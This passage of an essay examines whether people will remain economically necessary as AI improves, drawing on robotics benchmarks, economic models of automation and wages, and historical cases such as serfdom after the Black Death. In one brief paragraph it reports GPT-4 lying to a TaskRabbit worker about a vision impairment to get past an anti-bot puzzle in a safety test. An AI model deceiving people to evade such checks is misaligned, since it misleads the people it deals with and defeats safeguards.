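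In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models turned out to be good at controlling robots too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Its fifth attempt was strikingly good.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the wider trend. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, rates systems by their odds of beating a reference system. The best system's odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. A ninefold rise in odds would take a system from winning half its comparisons to winning nine in ten. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time also rose, from 25 to 43 per cent,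 after rising only eight points in the previous year. Robots are still slow, and most tasks tested on real robots remain unsolved.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows that language models still often fail at physical tasks, even in simulation. The testers gave each model control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice runs in which to write notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, and could use only what it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 43.

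Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, moving the beads of an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to a goal every time. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. On all the other tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. Across all the models tested, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry was put in the washing machine. Repairing a power station is more like loading a dishwasher than playing a toy piano, because the objects are awkward and small errors add up.

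Other tests found a similar weakness. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in October in which four leading language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but trailed it at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily, then lifted it steadily after being told to use the handles. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise software already trained to move the robot.

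Specialised systems are improving as well. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes it as slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's figures, which include 92 per cent success at unscrewing a light bulb but 36 per cent at screwing one in. Even with 96 per cent success, a factory robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would leave 40 for somebody to sort out, though one person could do that for several robots.

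Safety problems may delay the use of robots in places where people live and work. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then with control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when controlling the robot they often misread their surroundings. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't predict ordinary use.

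### When could AI maintain its own supply chain?

To do without human labour entirely, AI systems would need robots that could run the mines, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and build more robots. If this took 50 kinds of skilled work, and robots had an independent 95 per cent chance of mastering each by a certain date, they would have only an 8 per cent chance of mastering all 50 by then. But the chances probably aren't independent, because a general model that learned new physical tasks quickly could master several kinds of work at once, much as one mutation could have overcome several dependencies in the engineered bacteria.

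Playground projects from the three months of rapid progress that, within a year, the best system could complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for real robots, each in minutes and for about $12. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and the field has a poor forecasting record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 promised a robot in every household by 2020.

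Even if Playground is right, passing a benchmark is much easier than running a chip factory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that each step on a path to catastrophe needs its own evidence, and the same is true of each step towards self-sufficiency. Robots would have to work for months without human intervention, and people or machines would have to build millions of them. The evidence so far suggests that self-sufficiency is at least years away, but there is no good reason to count on it taking decades.

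An AI can pay people to do tasks it can't do itself, rather than wait for robots. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get past a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Since February 2026, the website RentAHuman has let AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, book people for errands. An AI that hires people still depends on human labor, but hardly on any particular person, and the people it hires may not know what their errands are for.

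### Legal standing

An AI system can't own property, become a party to a contract or go to prison. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent must name a human inventor, and a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires company directors to be human.

Companies are a partial substitute because they can own assets, sign contracts and pay damages. An AI can make a company's decisions while a human director signs them, and one director can sign for a business of any size. Even the director might be unnecessary. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that the rules on limited liability companies in some American states would already let software control a company with no human members.

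Answering for harm is harder to hand over to AI, because the threat of punishment works only on someone with something to lose. But a legislature could accept insurance or a deposit from an AI-run company instead. AI's dependence on people for legal standing is therefore the only one that could end overnight without any technical progress. It's also the one that voters can most directly preserve, although a required human step may not stay meaningful.

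### Will people stay needed?

In a talk to AI researchers in July 2026, Narayanan gave one of the fullest arguments that AI systems will keep needing people. He separates reliability from accuracy. A system that scores 70 per cent might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so someone has to check everything it does. His team measured whether systems give consistent results, handle small changes, detect their own failures, and fail in ways that people can repair. Across models from three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

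Narayanan expects people's effort to move from building things to evaluating them, as sailors moved from rowing ships to navigating them. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't check whether something is worth doing. Outside the laboratory, clinical trials take 10 to 15 years, regulation often forbids today's systems from doing useful work, and much professional knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks people using AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone, and that society should refuse to let AI own and run companies, even if it is aligned.

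But evaluation and planning are also tasks, and they are close to what Epoch tests. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI meets the required standard, as Epoch has begun to do with charts. Narayanan's reliability figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Latent Space. He could answer that mathematics is easy to check. Robot control is a better counterexample, because general-purpose models improved at it abruptly after specialists had made slow progress.

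Teams of people and AI may not keep their lead over AI alone either. For some years, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's programs gain little or nothing from human help. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, already considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, though its gaps have become harder to describe.

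Narayanan's argument is persuasive for hospitals, courts and large firms, which change slowly however capable AI becomes. It is weaker for an AI laboratory or a new company built around AI agents, which has no old routines to adapt. He also expects AI to become able to do all kinds of economically valuable work within a couple of decades, as reliability improves and the other barriers fall. People would then stay in charge because they had insisted on it through law and politics. They would no longer be load-bearing in the sense that the work would fail without them.

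| What people supply | Possible substitute | Trend in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text and examples to learn from | Archives of existing human work, synthetic data, automatic checks | Falling fast in mathematics and programming, slower where nobody can check answers automatically |
| Information about what people want | AI graders, simulated people, small paid samples | Still needed, but a small sample may be enough |
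| Research and judgement | AI agents, at first under human supervision | Falling quickly; no model yet meets Epoch's staff standard on the tasks it still tests |
| Physical work | Robots under the control of language models or specialised software | Still large; robot abilities rose sharply from September, with big gaps in handling objects |
| Upkeep of the whole supply chain | Robots able to run factories and build more robots | Still almost complete dependence, with no reliable date for its end |
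| Ownership, signatures and liability | Companies with few or no people in them, insurance, new laws | Mostly stable, but lawmakers could change it quickly |

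## If people remain a bottleneck, how much does that protect them?

AI systems still need people for judgement, physical work and legal standing, so people limit how far AI can expand parts of the economy. In standard economic analysis, what people earn from being a bottleneck depends less on how important their work is than on how easily something else can do it.

### Scarce partners and replaceable inputs

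Suppose an economy uses labour (L) and machines (K) to produce

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r).

Here a is the weight of labour, and r fixes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms can use one input in place of the other. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, like lorries and drivers. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, like human and machine translators. If employers compete for workers who are free to leave, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and labour's share of all income is

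aL^r / (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r).

With a = 0.5, L = 1 and one machine, output is 1 and labour gets half of it, whatever the elasticity. If the number of machines then grows to 100, an elasticity of 0.5 (r = −1) raises labour's share to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or 99 per cent. An elasticity of 2 (r = 0.5) lowers it to 0.5/(0.5 + 5), or 9 per cent.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 machines | Labour's share | Wage (0.5 at the start) | Output lost if everyone stops working |
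|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 100% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 17% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 1% |

When lorries need drivers and drivers are scarce, an extra lorry adds almost nothing because nobody is free to drive it. An extra driver puts an idle lorry on the road, so firms bid up drivers' pay. If the lorries drive themselves, the hundredth lorry is nearly as useful as the first, and a driver is worth only as much as the machine time he saves.

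Workers in the second row earn more than those in the first because the economy is much richer, even though their share of it is small. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes a more detailed model with the same pattern. Under its baseline assumptions, more AI raises the real wage but lowers labour's share.

The last column matters more than the wage for judging whether usefulness will protect people, because it shows how much damage they could threaten by withdrawing their work (1 − θ in Mohseni's notation). With 10,000 machines and an elasticity of 2, the wage is about fifty times what it was at the start, but output would fall by only 2 per cent if everyone stopped working. So people can grow much richer even as their work becomes almost irrelevant to output. By Mohseni's condition, there would still be room for a bargain, because people would need only 0.5 out of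 an output of 2,550 to live as they did on their original wages. But that assumes food, land and energy don't become more expensive.

So far, labour as a whole has fit the first row. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It also shows that a fixed elasticity no longer describes this relationship well once firms can move tasks from people to machines, which AI developers are trying to make possible.

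High pay gives firms a reason to try to automate the work. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, reports on research co-authored by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. It found that since 1980, American firms have often aimed automation at workers who earned a wage premium, even where other uses would have raised productivity more.

The incentive to automate is strongest for the last task that still needs people. Suppose making one unit of a product takes ten tasks of an hour each. If cheap machines take over nine of them, ten hours of labour make ten units instead of one, and an hour of labour is worth up to ten times as much. Once a machine can do the tenth task too, an hour of labour is worth only what it would cost to have the machine do the same work. If the tenth task needs a rare skill, the high pay in the meantime goes only to the few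 people who have it.

### Why firms would automate bottleneck work

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo takes this reasoning to its limit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from two premises.

1. Developers find out how to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, for which AI would control machines. It also includes therapy and nursing, because he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.
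2. The supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is necessary for output to keep growing, so the economy must either do ever more of it or see its value rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics, decision making, policing and national security. Supplementary work is not necessary for growth, so output can keep rising while the amount of this work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. It might include crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

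From these premises it follows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work.

1. Suppose that only people do some of the bottleneck work, and AI does the rest.
2. As compute grows, AI does more and more of its part. The number of people is fixed, so their part doesn't grow.
3. Output now can't keep growing unless the human part grows too, so the price of that work climbs.
4. A finite amount of compute could do the same work. Once the price is higher than what that compute could earn elsewhere, firms automate.

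People may keep doing some bottleneck work alongside AI, but growth no longer depends on them. The price of supplementary work never rises the way the price of bottleneck work does, so automating it may never be worth the compute.

This result weakens the proposal to make humans load-bearing more than any other. In Restrepo's model, firms automate work because it is a bottleneck, and growth does not depend on any work they leave entirely to people. His examples are also discouraging for human oversight, since AI would take over work such as decision making and policing. Judges might stay human, but only because the economy could grow without more of their work.

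Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo's paper argues most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo says this could happen, and to "much of today's work" rather than most of it. Even if it does, these workers would have little security, because nobody would have a strong reason to keep them either.

Scientists are no better protected. In an extension of the model where AI also does research, technical progress depends on the growth of compute instead of the number of human researchers.

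### What people would earn

Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, the value of compute determines wages. Suppose the compute needed to do an hour of a plumber's work could otherwise produce goods worth $40. No employer would pay a plumber more than $40 an hour, however rich the economy became. Pay wouldn't fall to zero either, because replacing the plumber would mean giving up $40 worth of other goods each hour. People who do supplementary work that firms haven't automated earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

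Output becomes a sum of what compute produces and what people produce, as in the last row of the table. Labour's share of income then can't exceed

H / (Q + H),

where Q is all the compute in the economy and H is the compute it would take to do everyone's work.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By the higher estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^27, eight million times as much as the computers. The limit on labour's share of income is therefore close to 100 per cent today, too high to hold that share down. If the computers' total doubled every year, it would match that of all human brains in about 23 years. At 10^30 operations a second, labour could get at most 0.8 per cent of income. At 10^54, a speculative figure for the distant future, people would share less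 than a cent of every trillion trillion dollars of income.

Brains are only a rough guide, because an AI might need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the share still collapses, about ten doublings earlier or later.

Labour's share of income can shrink to almost nothing without making workers poorer. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, provided that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. Some workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they did before AGI. If this wouldn't raise total output, they must already be adding at least that much in their current work. The proof covers only total wages, so many individual workers could still earn less.

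How abruptly people lose pay depends on what limits automation. If compute is short, wages adjust gradually. If developers are waiting for better algorithms, people with a skill that AI still lacks earn a large premium until a new system has it, when their pay drops at once. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

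### Could some essential work stay human?

The conclusion depends on its premises, including that compute can replace people in everything. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt this in *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper. Their example is sport, which spectators value partly because it involves human struggle and achievement. If people want more of such things as they get richer, being human could become a bottleneck.

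The three then show that the objection may not help much. Output can rise without limit if AI can do enough kinds of work, even if it can't do them all. For example, an economy could keep growing without producing any more football, even if footballers were irreplaceable.

People may still want humans to do work that machines can do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet people still prefer to watch humans play. A dying patient may want company from somebody who can feel grief, and many people believe that only a human should send another human to prison. But tastes change, and few parents would turn down a much more accurate diagnosis for their child because a machine made it. The moral case for human judges would also disappear once machines made fewer mistakes, unless people think that judgement by a fellow human matters in itself. These jobs also may not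 employ many people, since millions can watch the same few chess players.

Jones and Tonetti give a better reason to expect people to stay needed for a long time. In their model, production requires many tasks with an elasticity of 0.3 between them, so the tasks that improve most slowly hold back the rest. They call these tasks weak links. If machines became infinitely productive at a group of tasks, total output would rise only by a factor of

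(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95 per cent of all tasks infinitely well, output would grow only about 3.6-fold.

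In the long run, the split of income between labour and capital depends on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. If people must always do some essential task, capital's share of income falls towards zero and labour gets nearly all of it. If machines eventually do every task, capital gets all the income and growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and capital keeps about 37 per cent of income.

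If machines improve at the rate typical of American private business since 1950, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. People therefore could not tell from decades of steady growth whether their work was permanently essential or about to become unnecessary. If machines everywhere improved as fast as those in the computer industry, and could eventually do every task, the explosion would come before 2060.

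These dates are very uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. They calculate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have, but that figure falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate. Their findings are compatible with Restrepo's because they show how valuable human work would be if some essential tasks were never automated, while he assumes that all of them eventually are.

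The second premise could also fail, at least for a while. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018. They also cite an analysis of computer vision which found that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks machines could already do. That estimate may not apply to general-purpose AI, where the cost of one model can be spread over thousands of uses.

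*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of having people verify AI's work as the real bottleneck on growth. If AI produces far more than people can check, the economy fills up with work that looks valuable but isn't. Human checkers would then be scarce and well paid if firms bore the full cost of skipping the checks. But much of the harm falls on other people, so a firm can gain by skipping the checks. Firms may therefore treat checking as an avoidable expense even when it is essential to society.

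Slow automation doesn't guarantee safety either. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. Faster growth requires improvements to nearly every link, but an attacker who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Another common reply is that comparative advantage will keep people in work even if machines are better at everything. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2026) gives the example of compute that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one would produce $1,000 less than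 using it as an engineer, so the human gets the job.

A human doctor can keep her comparative advantage while her pay falls. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that one more unit adds only $500 of value in any use. If she does a fifth as much doctoring in an hour as that unit does, her hour is worth $100. If the unit's value falls to $50, her hour is worth $10.

In Restrepo's model, if compute is what limits automation, the value of compute falls as compute accumulates and then settles at a fixed level. Smith expects it to rise instead, because a richer society would want more from compute. Whether human wages keep pace with the economy depends largely on which of them is right.

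Restrepo also explains why people can't count on having a speciality to themselves. In the textbook account of trade, two countries each make what they are relatively best at. But if one country is much larger, as AI would be relative to people, the small one can't make enough of its speciality for both. The large country then makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

Within a firm, people can lose work even where they have a comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can run several adjacent steps as a chain. A firm might let AI do a step that a person does relatively better, because passing the work to the person and back to AI would cancel the gain from using the person.

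Smith claims only that well-paid human work is possible, provided AI faces some limit that people don't, such as a shortage of chips. If AI and people compete for the same energy and land, the owners of AI may outbid everyone else. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but stables took up valuable city land and the animals took time to look after, so people got rid of most of them. Smith therefore favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use. In that case, people's usefulness would not be enough to protect them without the law.

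In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett shows how scarce land could push wages down. Let output be AL^aK^b, where A is the level of technology, L counts both human and AI workers, K is capital, and a + b is less than 1 because the supply of land is fixed. The wage is proportional to AL^(a−1)K^b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital halves the wage, unless technology improves enough to make up for it.

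Barnett thinks remaining a bottleneck might protect people for many years, since AI would also speed up research. He expects wages to fall eventually, when technology approaches physical limits. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarce. AI workers could keep working at wages too low for a human to live on, so this floor would disappear. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

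Restrepo concedes that his proof about total wages fails if people and AI compete for another scarce resource, though he expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy as well. All these models also assume that AI systems and their owners pay for what they want rather than take it.

### Building AI that needs a partner

If being a bottleneck protects people only until a substitute arrives, one response is to build fewer substitutes. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish five kinds of technical change. A technology can make workers more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let novices do work that used to require an expert, or create new tasks. They conclude that only creating new tasks is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise. They blame the neglect of such technology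 partly on poor incentives and a widespread belief in automation, and consider remedies such as tax reform and intellectual property rights in workers' expertise.

The economist Joshua Gans was annoyed by the paper and says he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. His complaint is partly fair, because you often can't tell from a tool's design how it will affect jobs. A tool that doubles each translator's output creates work for translators if demand for translation more than doubles, and reduces it if demand grows by less.

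In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose building "white box agents", AI systems that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in partway through. If coding agents had learned to deliver only finished programs in machine code, they argue, software engineers would have had nothing to read or correct, and the agents would have replaced them instead of helping them. Today's coding agents write readable code, partly because public archives record how programmers built their software step by step. Law and medicine have no comparable archives. Unger and Narayanan also want AI to answer quickly enough for conversation, because people tend to delegate to a system that takes 20 minutes to answer each question.

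To train white box agents, developers would need records of how professionals work. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies such as Mercor and Meta are already collecting these records to automate the work. A lawyer who documents every step so an AI can assist her also produces training data for her replacement. But an AI that reveals its reasoning would be easier to check even if nobody needed the lawyer any more, so the programme could help human oversight without keeping people economically necessary.

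The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that efforts of this kind are worth prioritising. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he notes that companies already have huge incentives to make people with AI more productive. He argues that more work on it at best "somewhat prolongs" the period in which people add substantial value, and may not do even that, because it also speeds up AI development. He would rather give everyone an AI representative that is loyal to them and helps them use the power they already have. He would also require AI companies to let outsiders customise and align their models, so that many organisations could compete to serve users well.

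One commenter replied that an AI representative could do little for a worker who had nothing left to bargain with. A coauthor of *The Intelligence Curse* defended complementary AI, arguing that people who gain influence during the last years of human work would enter the next period in a stronger position. The coauthor added that the race to build AI that replaces people could have gone differently, because it owes a good deal to culture and to the beliefs of a few laboratories. Another commenter answered that replacing a person, where it works, is nearly always worth far more than assisting one.

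If Restrepo's premises hold, Greenblatt is right that complementary AI can't keep people needed permanently, because there would always be a reward for removing any remaining human bottleneck. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to get something that doesn't depend on their work staying scarce. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. In his model nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, so a person who owned one eight-billionth of it would grow richer along with the economy, even though nobody needed her work. But she would depend on governments and courts to defend her claim.

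## Does being needed lead to being treated well?

Economists who predict high pay for scarce workers usually assume that workers can quit and that employers have to pay them. For much of history, employers could use force instead. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows how being valuable can make a worker worse off when employers can use force.

### When scarcity makes force pay

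Their model has an employer, a worker and a task that may succeed or fail.

1. The employer chooses how much to invest in coercion, *g*. This can mean weapons, but also guards, confiscated identity papers or influence over the courts.
2. He offers the worker a deal, with pay if the task succeeds and perhaps punishment if it fails.
3. She can refuse. She then gets her outside option, the value *u* of the best life open to her elsewhere, but the employer hurts her on the way out, which leaves her with *u* − *g*.
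4. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Harder work raises the chance *a* that the task succeeds.

The employer offers just enough to stop her refusing, so she ends up with *u* − *g* either way. Each extra pound of threat lets him cut her pay for success by a pound. If she succeeds eight times in ten, a threat that cuts this pay by £10 saves him £8 on average, but if she succeeds only four times in ten, it saves him £4. Coercion therefore saves him the most when he wants a lot of effort, as he does when the work is valuable. This makes a coerced worker better off with a less productive employer, the opposite of what is usually true for free workers.

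A better outside option protects the worker. The employer must offer her more pay for success, so he settles for less effort and has less reason to threaten her. She gains from both the better outside option (*u*) and the reduced coercion (*g*).

When workers become scarce, the goods they make sell for more, and other employers offer them more too. Coercion rises when the gap widens between what a worker's success is worth to the employer and what the worker could get elsewhere. Suppose these are £100 and £40, a gap of £60. If a plague raises them to £130 and £50, the gap grows to £80 and coercion increases. If it raises them to £130 and £90, the gap shrinks to £40 and coercion falls.

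A worker who escapes from one estate may end up on another just as brutal, so each lord's coercion makes it easier for his neighbours to coerce their own workers. In the model, coerced workers also have a reason to learn skills that other employers want and to avoid becoming more useful to their current employer.

### Europe after the Black Death

Between 1347 and 1352, plague killed about 40 per cent of Europe's people. In England, real wages at first fell by about a fifth because prices soared, and the government capped pay. Wages then rose for roughly a century. Landlords as a group wanted to hold pay down, but each preferred paying more to leaving his land empty. Serfs, peasants legally tied to a lord's estate, slipped away to whoever made a better offer. About half the English population were serfs in 1300, but only a few thousand were by 1500.

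In much of eastern Europe, lords instead tied peasants more tightly to the land, mostly after 1500. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this happened because western Europe was buying eastern grain, which raised the value of a serf's work, and because eastern towns were too few and too weak to offer much of an escape.

Historians still disagree about the causes. The economist Evsey Domar proposed in 1970 that scarce labour leads to serfdom, because lords would otherwise have to pay high wages. Medievalists such as Michael Postan thought that scarcity had ended serfdom by improving the peasants' bargaining position. Robert Brenner objected in 1976 that population had fallen in both halves of Europe, so the outcome must have depended on the relative power of lords and peasants. Peters (2023), in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*, argues that serfdom was against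 rulers' interests, and that they imposed it where they relied on nobles to finance the state. If she is right, the nobles benefited from being needed, because they could refuse to fund the ruler, and the peasants suffered as a result.

The plague may not even have made labour scarce across the east. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) compared pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands before and after the Black Death. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France and central Italy, but farming continued or grew in much of central and eastern Europe, including Poland. Pollen is only indirect evidence of deaths, because it reflects how much land people farmed, and the study had too few sites to cover central and northern England. Still, the famous contrast between east and west may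 be between regions that the plague hit unequally.

Estonian records allow a cleaner test. Serfs there owed their German-speaking lords a set amount of work for each unit of land, and officials recorded the terms. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, used these records to compare manors after three plagues between 1601 and 1712. The last plague killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population. Manors lost anywhere from none to all of their people, and soil, roads and population density did not explain the differences between nearby manors.

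Lords demanded more work on manors that had lost more people. In 1732 they demanded an average of 27.5 days of work a week for each unit of about six hectares. A household typically held a quarter to a half of a unit, so its members owed roughly 7 to 14 days a week between them. Where the population loss was one standard deviation (a typical difference between manors) above average, lords demanded about 2.2 days more per unit. A second estimate of the increase, based on recorded plague deaths, is about 5 days, but the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10. The effects of the two earlier plagues were much smaller, at about half a day or less.

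Estonian lords controlled access to the towns and returned one another's runaways. The effect of labour scarcity was stronger where serfs had fewer alternatives, as the coercion model predicts. After serfdom was abolished in 1816–19, peasants could legally move but still owed labour for their land. Those who moved chose manors that demanded an average of 2.3 fewer days of labour a week per unit of land than the ones they left.

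### A minority that cities needed

The Black Death also shows how far usefulness protects an unpopular minority. Many Christians blamed Jews for the plague. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) covers 124 cities with a Jewish community and an estimated death rate. About half of these cities attacked or expelled their Jews.

During the Black Death, cities with higher death rates were less likely to persecute Jews, although they had more reason to look for someone to blame. This protective effect was stronger where Jews lent money or served traders. Jedwab and colleagues think that a badly hit city needed its remaining sources of credit and trade. The effect was weaker where people already believed antisemitic stories and disappeared where other moneylenders were close by.

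Being needed therefore lowered the risk, but the risk remained very high. The cities that persecuted their Jews grew more slowly over the following centuries, so many townspeople acted against their own economic interest. Protection that depends on other people's self-interest can fail when those people are angry, frightened, or wrong about what they need.

Being useful can also become dangerous once others can do the same work. Moneylending had made Jews valuable, but after the Protestant Reformation began in 1517, those in Protestant regions faced more competition from Christian moneylenders. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that persecution became more common there than in Catholic regions, especially in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders.

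### Chickens and horses

Farmed animals show that a species can be numerous without faring well. *Utilizing Flaxseed as an Antimicrobial Alternative in Chickens* puts the number of poultry alive today at about 27 billion, which makes them among the most successful birds ever if success means leaving many descendants. But people kill about nine chickens a year for every person on Earth, four times the rate in 1961 (Our World in Data, 2025).

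Their usefulness also determines how they live. Broilers, the chickens farmers raise for meat, now have up to five times the body mass they had in the mid-twentieth century (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018, *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*). *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* explains that fast growth saves feed, because a bird that reaches slaughter weight sooner needs less of it just to stay alive.

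Like mitochondria, broiler chickens are needed by a partner that controls how they reproduce. Broilers usually live for about six weeks, and many develop leg or heart problems because they grow so fast. Farmers keep the parent birds hungry because birds with these genes become too heavy to breed well if they eat freely. An illness costs the farmer money only if it reduces the amount of saleable meat. Slower-growing breeds would suffer less, but *The ‘sustainability gap’ of US broiler chicken production* describes the trade-off between better welfare, the land used for chicken farming and the amount of chicken people eat.

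Farmed birds have mostly gained better conditions from people who cared about them. The European Union banned bare battery cages for laying hens from 2012, even though the cages produced cheap eggs.

Working horses are an example of what can happen when the need ends. At first, railways increased the demand for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but engines had reduced the number to under two million by 1924. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about three million in 1960, an average fall of 5 per cent a year. Owners sent many old animals to slaughter and bred fewer new ones, which didn't require any hostility towards horses.

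The United States now has around seven million horses, kept mainly for sport and leisure, where engines have not replaced them. Many of them probably live better than the horses that pulled London's omnibuses in the 1890s, which wore out after about five years. Being valued for their own sake has done more for today's horses than being needed did for earlier ones, but there are far fewer horses now.

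Unlike animals, people can defend themselves by owning property, voting and refusing orders together. Political history gives better evidence of whether these defenses still work when a government needs its people less.

### Governments that live on oil

One premise of the gradual disempowerment argument is that states look after people mainly because they need them. If that is true, we should expect governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes to be less accountable to their citizens.

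In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. He suggested this was because low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for representation, oil money pays for police and soldiers, and an oil economy creates fewer of the educated, specialised workers who tend to organise politically.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in 2011. Many oil states were dictatorships before they found oil, and a badly run country may rely on oil because it has few other industries. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and checked whether they became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil and minerals. In general they didn't, and some results suggested they became more democratic.

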